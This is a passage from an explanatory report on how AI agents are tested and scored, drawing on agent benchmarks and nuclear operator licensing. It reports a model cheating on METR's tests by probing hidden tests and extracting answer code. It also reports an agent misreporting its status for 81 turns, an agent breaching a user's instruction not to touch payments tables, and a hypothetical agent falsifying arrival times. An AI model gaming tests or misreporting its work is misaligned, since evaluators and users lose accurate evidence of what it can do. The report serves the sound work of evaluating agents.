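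Model judges also disagree with one another. Dong and colleagues gave two models from different companies the same instructions and the same 150 complete records. The models disagreed on 74 of them, about either the verdict or the kind of failure, and people had to review every one. *OSWorld 2.0* uses model judges only for things that a program cannot assess, such as whether an email suits its context. The judge answers a list of yes-or-no questions, which were accepted only after being tested on correct results and on wrong results that are easily mistaken for correct ones. Model judgements contribute 11.53% of the total score.

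Human examiners are the most likely to recognise a good solution that nobody expected, or a harmful action that no rubric covers. But they are slow and expensive, and a person who has read thirty records may overlook a wrong digit that a program would find every time. Two examiners may also judge the same performance differently. The NRC's boundary conditions partly address this by requiring examiners to agree on what counts as failure before the operator enters the simulator.

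The supply desk could use all of these scoring methods. A program can check times, stock levels and signatures. A model judge can apply a rubric to the handover note, and a pharmacist can grade a sample of the same notes to see whether the judge agrees with her.

### From many checks to one score

At this point the testers have a long list of results for each run, and most readers want one number. The two usual ways of combining them are *partial credit* and *all-or-nothing* scoring. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves by exploring new environments, gives formulas for both. Each of N tasks gets a score s between 0 and 1, and then:

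- Partial score = 100 × (sum of all the scores s) / N
- Binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

If an agent scores 1, 0.9 and 0.5 on three tasks, its partial score (the average) is 80 and its binary score (the percentage of tasks with full marks) is 33.3. *OSWorld 2.0* added partial credit for its long tasks because it distinguishes an agent that nearly finished from one that did nothing. Binary scoring shows how often the user could take the result without repairing it, but it becomes much harsher as the number of checks grows. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each check, it would pass all 27 on a typical *OSWorld 2.0* task only about a quarter of the time.

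Neither rule accounts for some mistakes being far worse than others. In a reactor examination, the NRC identifies *critical tasks*, actions that matter to the safety of the plant or the public. On the supply desk, getting a second signature for morphine could be a critical task. The table compares two invented agents on the same night. The testers made 50 checks, one for each of the 40 orders and ten for everything else, including the signature. Agent A handled 39 orders on time but released the morphine without a second signature. Agent B was late with four orders and did everything else correctly.

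| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Orders handled on time | 97.5% | 90% |
| Partial credit over 50 checks | 96% | 92% |
| All 50 checks passed | Fail | Fail |
| At least 36 orders on time and no critical task failed | Fail | Pass |

Agent A scores higher than Agent B on both percentages, and all-or-nothing scoring gives them the same result. Under the last rule, only Agent B is fit to work the night shift. Agent A fails even though the patient got the right dose, because the signature exists to catch theft and rare dosing errors. Most nights without a signature will end well, so one good outcome doesn't make skipping it acceptable. An average would let an agent make up for the missing signature by delivering bandages on time.

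The hospital could try to get the same result by giving the signature more weight. If it counted as much as six ordinary checks, an agent that did everything else correctly would score 49 out of 55, or 89%, and fall just short of a 90% standard. But on a busier night with 400 orders, the same agent would score 409 out of 415, or 98.6%, and pass. A missing signature shouldn't matter less because the agent had more routine work to do.

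A rule this strict needs safeguards against unfair failures. The NRC requires that a critical task have a cue to act, feedback on whether the action is working, a way to succeed and a measurable standard. The cue need not reveal that the action is critical. Classifying an emergency during a simulator scenario doesn't qualify, because the operator gets no feedback on whether the classification was right. On the supply desk, the easiest requirement to overlook is a way to succeed. If the scenario omits a second member of staff who can sign at 03:00, the agent must either break the rule or leave a patient in pain.

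Examiners can't foresee every dangerous thing an operator might do, so the NRC also lets them identify critical tasks after the scenario. An action that endangers the plant can become a critical task even if the operator later repairs the damage. Agent testers need a similar provision, because authors won't think to write a check for every harmful action, such as deleting the stock database to clear a backlog. But a tester who dislikes a result could then look for a reason to fail the agent. The NRC limits this risk by applying the same written criteria to critical tasks whether examiners identify them before or after the scenario.

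### Two published tests

The choice of scoring rule greatly affects published results. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks set in four simulated office projects that each last several weeks. The agent has to produce work such as financial models and board presentations from hundreds of emails, chat messages and documents. In the June 2026 results, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric pass rate of any model, but it met every criterion on only 3% of tasks.

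Some of the 97% of the model's work that failed may still have been usable, because all-or-nothing scoring penalizes a formatting error as heavily as a wrong conclusion. Artificial Analysis found that both remained common even among the strongest models. A client could fix the formatting in a minute but might never discover the wrong conclusion. Readers would need to know which criteria were critical to judge how much of the work was usable. The tasks were also hard for models at the time. On 31 of them, no model scored above 50% under the rubric.

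AA-Briefcase also includes pairwise comparisons, in which a grader decides which of two models' submissions has the better analysis and which looks more professional. The results contribute to an Elo rating, a system from chess that ranks players by their wins and losses against one another. These comparisons capture qualities that are hard to put in a rubric, but they cannot serve as a performance standard because the better of two submissions may still be unacceptable.

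The best configuration in the original *OSWorld 2.0* paper was Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting. It completed 20.6% of tasks in full and had a partial score of 54.8% on the same runs, so it earned an average of 43% of the credit on the tasks it did not complete. The scoring rule can also reverse a ranking. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on partial credit (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks in full (13.0% against 18.2%).

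OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the company's new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This figure and the 20.6% from three months earlier measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that performance more than tripled.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20.6% | 72.6% |
| What it measures | Tasks completed in full | Average credit per task |
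| Tasks | All 108 | The 82 that work without internet access |
| Version of the test | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| Reasoning setting | Highest | Whichever scored best |

The closest figure for Opus 4.8 is its partial score of 54.8%, which would make the gain about 18 points. Even that comparison is loose, because the tasks and the version differ. Models also made real progress under the stricter rule. A later copy of the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* page lists Claude Opus 5 as completing 44.33% of tasks in full, with a partial score of 77.67%.

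Two results that are both labelled "partial score" may not be comparable either. Steel.dev, which tracks agent results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%, slightly above Opus 5, but notes that Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading for that run. Testers must also decide how to treat tasks that produce no valid result. In *RSIAgent*, one of the 82 tasks failed during set-up, and the researchers counted it as zero, which could lower a score by up to 1.2 points. The Singapore institute, by contrast, left out runs that hit its limit on actions.

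### Success by forbidden means

An agent can also reach the required result in a way the tester never meant to allow. At the supply desk, it might change the recorded arrival times so that late orders appear on time, and a program that compared timestamps would give it full marks.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, encountered this problem on a large scale when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

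METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, a model it tested hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests for its final answer. In another, the same model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

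The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs. Its usual rule treats them as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Leaving them out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

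Cheating is usually scored as failure, which seems right for measuring what a model will deliver when it has to follow the rules. This may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success overstates what the model can do. Finding a hidden answer takes some skill, but not the skill the task was meant to measure, and a real software project has no answer key to find.

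The missing runs were not a random sample, so leaving them out is not a neutral compromise. Without them, METR had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is very wide. All three estimates also count any undetected cheating as success.

Testers can reduce cheating by stating clearly what the agent may not do. METR believes that the wording of the task and the harness's instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Clear rules also help testers tell cheating from ingenuity. A supply agent that borrows six vials from a neighbouring hospital may surprise the task's author, but it has supplied the wards, whereas one that edits the arrival times has passed the check without supplying them.

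METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

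## Repeated runs and long tasks

A single successful run shows that a supply-desk agent can get the second signature for the morphine. The hospital also needs it to get the signature every night, and to keep following the rules at 05:00, after seven hours of other work. A score from one attempt at each scenario doesn't separate these abilities. Suppose two agents each pass 50 of 100 scenarios. The first passes the same 50 every time, while the second has a 50% chance of passing each of the 100. The hospital could use the first agent on the kinds of night it handles and leave the rest to a clerk, but it couldn't leave the second unsupervised on any night.

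### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Testers can tell the two agents apart by running each scenario several times. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k runs, and *pass^k* is the share that it solves in all k runs. If the agent has a chance p of solving a particular task, and the result of one run doesn't affect the next, then:

- Chance of at least one success in k runs = 1 − (1 − p)^k
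- Chance of success in all k runs = p^k

Averaging these chances over all tasks gives the expected pass@k and pass^k. With four runs, the agent that always passes the same 50 scenarios scores 50% on both measures. The agent with a 50% chance of passing each scenario has an expected pass@4 of 94% and an expected pass^4 of 6%.

Pass@k suits tasks where a good result is easy to recognise, as when a programmer asks for four versions of a function and keeps the one that works. It doesn't suit the supply desk, because the vials have already left the storeroom by the time anyone notices a wrong delivery.

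Two tests from 2026 report both measures. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) set agents 676 tasks on macOS, such as looking up a release year in the browser and adding a reminder with that date. The best configuration was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a harness with command-line access and a library of ready-made skills. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) used 100 everyday tasks based on real requests to AI assistants. It tested twelve models in up to five harnesses, with three attempts at each of three levels of reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average.

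The table compares the measured results with those expected from the same single-run rate if the agent were equally likely to succeed on every task and its runs were independent.

| | Single attempt | At least once in k | All k |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAgentBench, Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, k = 4 | 73.7% | 85.2% | 58.6% |
| Equal chance on every task | 73.7% | 99.5% | 29.5% |
| ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra, k = 3 | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
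| Equal chance on every task | 62.5% | 94.7% | 24.4% |

All three MacAgentBench figures come from the same configuration, so they can be compared. If every attempt had the same 26.3% chance of failing, Claude Opus 4.6 would fail all four attempts on only 0.5% of tasks (0.263^4). It actually failed all four on 14.8%. It also solved twice as many tasks in all four attempts as this assumption implies, so its failures cluster in particular tasks.

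The remaining 26.6% of tasks had mixed results, and the agent succeeded in about 57% of its attempts at them. So more than half of all its failed attempts came from tasks that it never solved. More attempts would not help much with those tasks, but a tester can identify them and avoid assigning them to the agent. The mixed tasks are harder for a user to deal with, because one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

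Skill coverage explains part of the clustering. Claude Opus 4.6 had a single-run average of 73.7%, but it succeeded in 89.4% of attempts on tasks that OpenClaw's skill library covered and 45.6% of attempts on tasks that the library didn't cover.

Pass^k also reveals differences that pass@k hides. In the same harness, GPT-5.4 solved 82.8% of tasks at least once, close to Claude's 85.2%. But it solved 38.5% in all four attempts, 20 points below Claude. Fu and colleagues conclude that the two models can solve a similar set of tasks, but Claude is far more consistent.

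The four attempts at each task probably used different variants of it, however. Fu and colleagues started from 169 tasks, some new and some adapted from an earlier test, and made four variants of each, with different names, dates and wording. Every published pass@4 and pass^4 figure corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 169 (144 and 99 for the best configuration), which suggests that they counted one attempt at each variant. Using variants is closer to real use, where people rarely phrase a request the same way twice. But if so, some of the mixed results may reflect harder variants, and the table can't show how often the agent's result would change on an identical task.

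Some apparent inconsistency comes from the grading. ShellBench uses a model judge on 90 of its 100 tasks. When Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. A grading fault can also make an agent fail the same task every time. According to *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on another agent tested on MacAgentBench, the official scoring program gave no credit on any of twelve clock tasks. That agent worked on physical Macs instead of virtual ones, so the fault may not have affected Claude's results.

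How consistent an agent appears also depends on what counts as a pass. One task in Koc and colleagues' ShellBench requires agents to choose a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at, and to name the files that support the choice. Across all models and harnesses, agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed in only 152, mostly because they failed to name the required files.

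An agent's average pass rate can stay steady while its individual results change. In ShellBench, the median standard deviation of a configuration's average pass rate between attempts was only about two percentage points. Yet GPT-6 Astra both passed and failed in about a quarter of its sets of three attempts. If ten tasks change from pass to fail and ten others from fail to pass, the average stays the same, but twenty users get a different result.

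### How errors add up over a long task

Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. If an agent must complete n steps, each with the same independent chance p of success, and any error makes the whole task fail, its chance of finishing is p^n. With a 99% chance of success per step, it finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and raising that chance to 99.9% raises the completion rate to about 90%.

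| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Below 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Under this formula, an agent must cut its error rate tenfold to handle a task ten times as long equally well. An agent can therefore look almost perfect on single actions and still be useless for long tasks. But the formula makes three assumptions, and the evidence contradicts all of them to some degree.

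If an agent had the same 80% chance of completing each subtask, it would complete 64% of tasks with two subtasks, 51% with three and 41% with four. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines how success actually falls as tasks get longer. It defines a task's length as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, such as eight for finding and buying headphones under $200. Counting the agent's own actions would make a short task look long whenever the agent repeated a mistake.

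In some settings, the researchers lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps, such as a permission check on a computer. In others, they joined several tasks into one. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, with three runs at each level of task length. Success rates stayed fairly steady or fell gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after very small extensions on web tasks and later on operating-system and database tasks. On robot tasks, success rates fell steeply almost from the start.

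A constant error rate would produce a smooth curve. The most likely explanation for the sudden drop is that errors become more common as the task grows, and the failed runs show how this could happen. In one example, a user tells a database agent never to touch the payments tables. Much later, during a clean-up, the agent proposes deleting an index on one of them, although the instruction is still in the text it receives. A test of the clean-up alone would not reveal this error, because it would not include the earlier instruction.

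Wang, Bai and colleagues used a model judge to sort failures into seven kinds. They attribute 72.5% to what happened during the run, including poor plans, misread instructions and accumulated mistakes, and 27.5% to memory limits, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. These shares are less certain than the drop. On 40 failed runs, the judge's agreement with one human annotator had a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two experts was only 0.61, so the shares depend partly on whose classifications the judge matches. Both agents used models from 2025, and the performance of newer models may not collapse until tasks are much longer.

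The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but one mistake can cause many others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited. For its remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. A tester who counted these as 81 errors would calculate a very high error rate per step, even though they all came from one misunderstanding.

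The same study traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the first fault that led to the failure. Half of these faults occurred in the first 18% of the run, and the visible failure typically came much later. Testers who look only at the last few actions will therefore often miss the cause. The finding doesn't prove that early steps are riskier, because the first of several mistakes would tend to come early even with a constant error rate.

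Errors that cluster in particular tasks can also make the formula too pessimistic. Suppose an agent has a 99.9% chance of completing each step correctly on half of its tasks and a 98.1% chance on the other half. Its average is 99%, so the formula predicts that it will finish 37% of 100-step tasks. It would actually finish 90% of the first group and 15% of the second, or about 53% overall.

**No recovery.** Agents can notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent made an error on 1% of steps but repaired nine out of ten errors before they did harm, its chance of finishing 100 steps would rise from 37% to 90%. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a harness that divides a task into subtasks and has a separate auditor inspect the results after each one. The harness raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 69.7% to 77.2%. It also starts each subtask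 with a fresh context, so the audits may not account for the whole gain.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports that many runs kept improving over long periods, including runs that never passed. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of 15 models, solved 37 of the 77 tasks.

Agents often fail to use the information they need to recover. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. An agent or tool detected a problem in 31% of all the failed runs, but no response removed the underlying error. These figures can't show how often agents recover in general, because the sample included only failed runs, and most runs with a successful repair would have succeeded. A language model annotated the runs, though Wang, Wen and colleagues compared its findings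 with existing human labels.

They judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Likewise, if a supply agent has misunderstood which vials are reserved, restarting it at 01:00 with the same misunderstanding won't protect those vials.

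### The same subtask, alone and inside a project

The formula can't predict how an agent will do over a whole assignment, so testers have to give the agent one. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tests agents on 32 everyday projects collected from people with diverse backgrounds. The simulated world has 70 web applications and 194 services that keep track of changes, and agents can also write and run code. Later stages of a project depend on decisions, calculations and files from earlier ones. A run can take thousands of steps.

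Programs check the final state of the environment, and graders apply rubrics to the files the agent produced. Each project has 195 scoring criteria on average. The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a more elaborate one, but no configuration completed an entire project.

The last result depends on all-or-nothing scoring, which is very harsh with this many criteria. Even an agent with an independent 99% chance of meeting each of the 195 would meet them all only 14% of the time. The subtask results are more worrying because they show that the agents fell far short of finishing, so small omissions at the end can't explain the failures.

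Chua also gave agents some of the same subtasks in isolation and scored them by identical criteria. The agents did substantially worse on these subtasks inside complete projects. This rules out the simplest explanation for poor results on long projects, that the projects contain harder work.

The comparison leaves two explanations open. Earlier stages may have left the agent with wrong figures or missing files, or the agent may have become worse at the work as its record of past actions grew. A tester could separate these explanations by starting an agent in the middle of a project with correct results from every earlier stage, then repeating the test with a long history of earlier actions added. If the history made no difference, mistakes from earlier stages would be the main problem, and checks between stages might fix it.

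Programming work has similar dependencies. Deng and Chen point out in *EvoClaw* that most tests use isolated tasks, while real teams keep extending the same code and must preserve what already works.

### How many runs, and how long

The number of runs needed depends on how good the agent is supposed to be. If it succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99% (a 95% confidence interval). Twenty runs can therefore show that an agent usually succeeds, but they are too few to distinguish a good agent from a poor one.

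The airline's standard for its booking agent was 98 successes in 100. Suppose it wants to distinguish an agent that meets this standard from one that succeeds only 95% of the time. In 300 independent runs, the better agent would fail about six times and the worse one about fifteen. If the airline accepts at most eight failures, it will wrongly pass the worse agent about 3% of the time and correctly pass the better one about 85% of the time. The airline therefore needs hundreds of runs to distinguish 98% reliability from 95% with this accuracy.

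Those runs should cover many different scenarios. If an agent never solves 15% of the tasks in its job, as in MacAgentBench, a random set of ten scenarios has about a one-in-five chance of containing none of those tasks. Running the same ten scenarios thirty times each would produce 300 results and could still miss those failures. Running 300 different scenarios once each gives a better estimate of the overall success rate than running 100 scenarios three times each.

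Repeating the same scenario instead tests whether the agent's success on it was luck. Three or four repeats are a weak check. An agent with an 80% chance of solving a task will solve it three times in a row about half the time, so many unreliable results will count as consistent under pass^3. For a critical task such as the morphine signature, the hospital should repeat the scenario far more times and choose k to match how the agent will be used. An agent with a 99% chance of getting the signature on any night has only a 74% chance of getting it on 30 nights in a row.

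Researchers seldom repeat long tasks this often because it is expensive. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) puts the cost of running all of LoopsBench, a set of long programming tasks, at $11,354 for a single run. The study tested a random quarter of the tasks at each difficulty level instead. *DeliverBench* (2026), which sets eleven professional projects with 150 subtasks in total, reports one outcome for each agent on each project. Such results can show where an agent fails, but not whether it would fail in the same place again.

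Single runs are also poor evidence for rankings. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents make programs run faster, excluded its older results from its main comparison because four of the twelve agents had run only once per task, too few runs to rank agents a few points apart. For eight other agents, it reported the median of three runs. The median estimates typical performance reasonably well, but it doesn't show the worst run, which a hospital would most want to see.

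An agent should be called reliable only for task lengths that have been tested. Wang, Bai and colleagues found sudden drops in performance as tasks got longer, so good results at two and four hours don't guarantee a good result at eight. The hospital should test several lengths to find where performance starts to fall, and then run complete eight-hour shifts in which the agent has to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions. The number of orders and the links between them matter as much as the hours, since an agent could spend most of a quiet night waiting.

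Shorter tests can still provide much of the evidence. The hospital could run hundreds of two-hour stretches to measure routine reliability and use a smaller number of full shifts to look for problems that build up. If it can't run enough full shifts, it could limit the agent to two hours at a time and have a clerk check the stock, the reserved vials and the outstanding orders before each new stretch. The hospital would then have to test the clerk's check as part of the system.

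## How trained human operators are tested

A candidate for a US reactor operator's licence performs fifteen short tasks and two or three simulator scenarios, which last an hour to an hour and a half each. This is a very small sample, since an airline would need hundreds of runs to tell 98% reliability from 95%. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still relies on the result to decide who may control a reactor. It has published revisions of its examination rules since 1983, and many of those rules concern how to learn as much as possible from a few performances.

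Revision 12 of its manual, published in September 2021, divides the operating test into two parts. In the walkthrough, one candidate performs single tasks for one examiner. In the simulator test, a crew of candidates runs a simulated plant. A reactor operator works the controls, while a senior reactor operator directs the crew and takes a broader version of the test.

### Single tasks and alternate paths

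The walkthrough consists of *job performance measures*, which are tasks, each with its own performance standard. A candidate reactor operator gets four administrative tasks, such as checking the staffing of a shift, and eleven tasks on plant systems. Eight of the systems tasks concern systems that operators run from the control room, and the other three take place out in the plant.

The examiner describes the starting conditions, tells the candidate what to achieve and then watches. In one of the manual's examples, the candidate has to reopen the main steam valves while the pressure difference across them is below 200 psi. A steam pipe then breaks, and she has to close two valves before two areas of the plant reach their maximum safe temperatures, which happens about eight minutes after the alarms. Whoever writes a task marks at least two of its steps as *critical steps*, which the candidate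 must carry out accurately, in the right order and on time. She can still pass after missing one if she goes back and does it properly, and hasn't harmed the plant in the meantime.

Candidates can't operate valves in a working plant for a test, so they describe many of the actions while standing at the equipment. The NRC tries to keep this close to a real performance. A candidate has to explain that she is turning the wheel clockwise and watching the stem move inward until she feels resistance, and the examiner tells her what she would see and hear. She gets no credit for only pointing at the valve and saying it is closed. Even a detailed description is weaker evidence than closing a real valve, because the feedback comes from a person who knows the right answer.

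In four to six of the eleven system tasks, a piece of equipment or an instrument fails partway through, so the normal procedure no longer works. The NRC calls these *alternate path* tasks. The candidate has to notice the unexpected response, work out what it means and switch to another method. The starting instructions must not reveal that anything will go wrong, and the task may end in a different state from the one the examiner asked for. Candidates learn in their briefing that some tasks will include a failure, but the plant's staff may not tell them how many.

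An alternate path task tests whether the candidate notices a problem and switches to another method. She doesn't have to invent that method, because the plant's procedures must already lead to it. She must also be able to complete it without the rest of a crew. Exam writers keep long chains of failures for the simulator.

To pass the walkthrough, a reactor operator must complete at least 12 of the 15 tasks, including at least two of the administrative ones. Someone who had memorised the normal sequences and carried them out without looking at the gauges would fail every task with an alternate path. Even if there were only four such tasks, she could complete no more than 11 and would fail the walkthrough.

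The hospital could build an equivalent for its supply desk cheaply. The tester asks the agent to book a courier, and the booking system accepts the order but never assigns a driver. The hospital's rules give a telephone number for such cases. The agent fails the task if it follows the normal procedure and reports the courier as booked.

### A crew in the simulator

Up to three candidates run the simulated plant together. Each candidate reactor operator takes a turn at the reactor controls and another at the controls for the rest of the plant. The NRC sets a minimum number of events that each candidate must face over the whole set of scenarios.

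| Event | Reactor operator | Senior reactor operator without an earlier licence |
|---|---|---|
| A deliberate change to the nuclear reaction, such as moving control rods | 1 | 1 |
| A normal operation, such as starting a feed pump | 1 | 1 |
| A failed instrument or component | 4 | 4 |
| A major transient, which sets off the plant's protective systems | 2 | 2 |
| Taking over by hand from an automatic function | 1 | 1 |
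| Applying the technical specifications, the operating limits in the plant's licence | 0 | 2 |

A failure counts towards the minimum number a reactor operator must face only if she has to respond with an action the examiner can check. Telephoning a colleague to open a valve isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether she can control the system herself. If a planned event doesn't happen, the examiners can run part of a spare scenario so that every candidate still faces the required number. A tester of AI agents could also run part of a spare scenario after a supply-desk run in which the vials have gone before the night manager asks for them.

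A typical scenario has two to four abnormal events and then one or two major transients, which require the crew to use its emergency procedures. One or two more things fail after that. The NRC treats these numbers as targets, and its chief examiner may accept a scenario outside them for stated reasons. But every scenario must have at least two critical tasks planned in advance. A critical task must help restore a safety function, be essential to the emergency strategy, or prevent a new threat to the plant's safety.

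The late failures matter because they can force the crew to change its plan. One example in the manual involves two auxiliary feedwater pumps, which supply the steam generators that carry heat away from the reactor. Early in the scenario, the second pump shuts down during a routine test. The crew stops the test and learns that the pump would still be available in an emergency. When the emergency comes, the first pump fails in the same way, and the crew has to reset the second by hand and use it. The NRC counts the two failures as separate events because they call for different actions.

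Scenarios should also include faults that build up, such as a small leak that grows or a pump that vibrates before it fails. Examiners can learn much from how a crew handles a worsening plant, whereas a sudden failure often leaves operators with little to do but watch. The same warning should not always lead to the same emergency. If every small leak in a steam generator ended in a burst tube, candidates could prepare for the burst without diagnosing anything. The NRC adds that triggering failures based on the state of the plant or the crew's actions is often better than following a fixed timetable.

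Human candidates know that they are being tested and expect something to happen, so the NRC warns against long gaps between events, which may cause them undue stress. Avoiding these gaps makes the test somewhat less realistic, because a real shift can be uneventful for hours. A candidate's alertness during a busy ninety minutes is therefore poor evidence of how alert she will be near the end of a quiet night.

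### From mistakes to a verdict

After the scenarios, the examiners list each candidate's *performance deficiencies*, which are actions, omissions or statements that fall short of an established standard. They assign each deficiency to one or two competencies. The four competencies for reactor operators are diagnosing conditions, using procedures, operating controls and communicating. Senior operators have two more.

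Each of a reactor operator's competencies has three factors, scored from 0 to 3. An ordinary deficiency costs 1 point, a significant one costs 2 and a failure to complete a critical task costs 3. A deficiency is significant if, for example, it causes an unplanned change of more than 10% of the reactor's rated power. The NRC uses a milder scale for communication. The grade for a competency is then a weighted sum of its factor scores s, with weights w of about one third each:

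Grade = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

To pass, a candidate normally needs a grade above 1.8 in every competency and no more than one failed critical task. The communication grade may be lower if all the others are at least 2.0.

Suppose a candidate fails one critical task because she misdiagnoses a fault, and makes no other mistake. She scores 0 on one diagnosis factor and 3 on the other two, so her diagnosis grade is about (0 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 2.0, and she passes. One ordinary deficiency under another diagnosis factor would lower the grade to about 1.7, and she would fail however well she handled the controls. She would also fail if she failed a second critical task, whatever her grades were.

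The NRC's grading is therefore more lenient than the supply-desk rule, which fails the agent for one missing signature. Examiners can still recommend failing a candidate for one error with serious safety consequences, or passing someone whose several errors had little or no effect on safety, but they must justify the exception in writing and the NRC's central licensing office must agree. This leniency makes more sense for a person who will work in a crew than for an agent that will run a desk alone at night.

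### Rules that protect the result

A candidate who has rehearsed a scenario may only be repeating what they practised, so every simulator scenario has to be new or significantly changed. At least two of its events must be new compared with the plant's previous two examinations, and candidates must not be able to recognise the scenario from its starting conditions or the order of events. An old event can count as new if it now requires different actions.

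The NRC is less strict about single tasks. At least two of a reactor operator's eleven system tasks must be new or significantly changed, including one with an alternate path. The other nine can come unchanged from the plant's own collection. Up to three tasks can come from the last two examinations if the exam writers choose them at random. Candidates may have practised many of the unchanged tasks, but they don't know which will come up, and a licensed operator should be able to do all of them.

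Several crews can take the same scenario on one day if the examiners keep them apart until all have finished, but the next day's crews need different material. In its *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* (2025), which answers questions about the examination, the NRC refuses to let a plant reuse the material the next day even if the candidates sign a confidentiality agreement, because it considers a ban on reuse the most effective way to keep the examination from leaking.

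People who know what is in the examination may not coach the candidates or sign off on their training. One questioner complains that this rule ties up too many staff, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps it, with some room for exceptional cases. Another asks whether a locked examination room may have removable ceiling tiles. The NRC advises locking the papers in a cabinet if the room will be empty for long and someone could climb over the wall unseen.

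A developer who adjusts an agent after studying its test scenarios is much like an instructor who has seen the examination. The simulator can also reveal information about the test, so staff reset the digital recorders before each scenario to prevent a crew from reading the history of the previous run. An agent's tester likewise has to clear old logs and saved files, especially because some agents search for hidden answers.

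Hints during the test would weaken the result too. The staff who play colleagues on the telephone provide only what the candidates ask for, and examiners monitor the calls. A qualified stand-in can fill an empty position in a crew but can't coach the others. Examiners must even avoid a tone of voice that suggests the candidate has made a mistake. The ordinary simulated operator in Tang and colleagues' planning tests would break the rule against hints, because nearly all its replies to a wrong plan included the fact needed to correct it.

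Examiners may ask follow-up questions only about something they observed during the test, such as why a candidate took an unexpected action or what she meant by a remark. If her answers reveal a severe misunderstanding of the system, the examiner can fail her on a task even though she completed it correctly. With senior operators, the examiner first asks about the technical specifications without indicating which events involved them, so that the question doesn't hint at the answer.

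Testers can question an agent too, but its explanation may not match what led to the action. Changing one detail of the scenario and running it again is probably more informative. If the agent called the pharmacist because it understood the conflict over the reserved vials, it should still call her when the order comes from someone else or concerns another medicine.

Colleagues can hide a candidate's weaknesses by catching her errors. If a crew member stops her before she presses the wrong switch, the examiners still record the deficiency as if she had pressed it. They then work out what would have happened, so an error that a colleague corrected can count as a failed critical task. Examiners are more lenient when a candidate corrects her own misunderstanding before acting on it. A candidate who notices another person's error and does nothing may share responsibility for it, because the examiner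 can conclude that she agreed.

Whether this rule suits an AI agent depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose one model runs the supply desk and a second checks its orders. A tester judging the first model alone should include the mistakes that the second caught, but a tester judging whether the two together can run the desk should count only the mistakes that reached the wards.

### When the control room is on trial

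Control rooms are validated in a separate procedure called *integrated system validation*. Operators work through scenarios much as candidates do, but the procedure tests the control room rather than the operators. The NRC examines the designers' whole method, including who takes part, what simulator they use and how they analyse the data. According to the OECD-NEA review, this kind of validation came first when five experts rated topics by how important they were to the NRC's reviews and how urgently guidance was needed.

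In a licensing examination, examiners assume the simulator is sound and test the candidate's competence, whereas in a validation, designers assume the crew is competent and test the control room. The same mistake can therefore lead to different conclusions. Examiners record a deficiency against a candidate who misreads a gauge and starts the wrong pump, but if an operator does this during a validation, the designers have to ask whether the gauge is hard to read and whether other crews would make the same mistake.

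The two procedures also differ in what happens after a failure. Under one NRC acceptance criterion, a control room can pass if the crew meets the criteria for each scenario, either on the first attempt or after the designers have fixed the failures. A candidate who fails can't fix her weakness and then repeat the same scenario. The NRC requires her retake to use items that were not in her original test.

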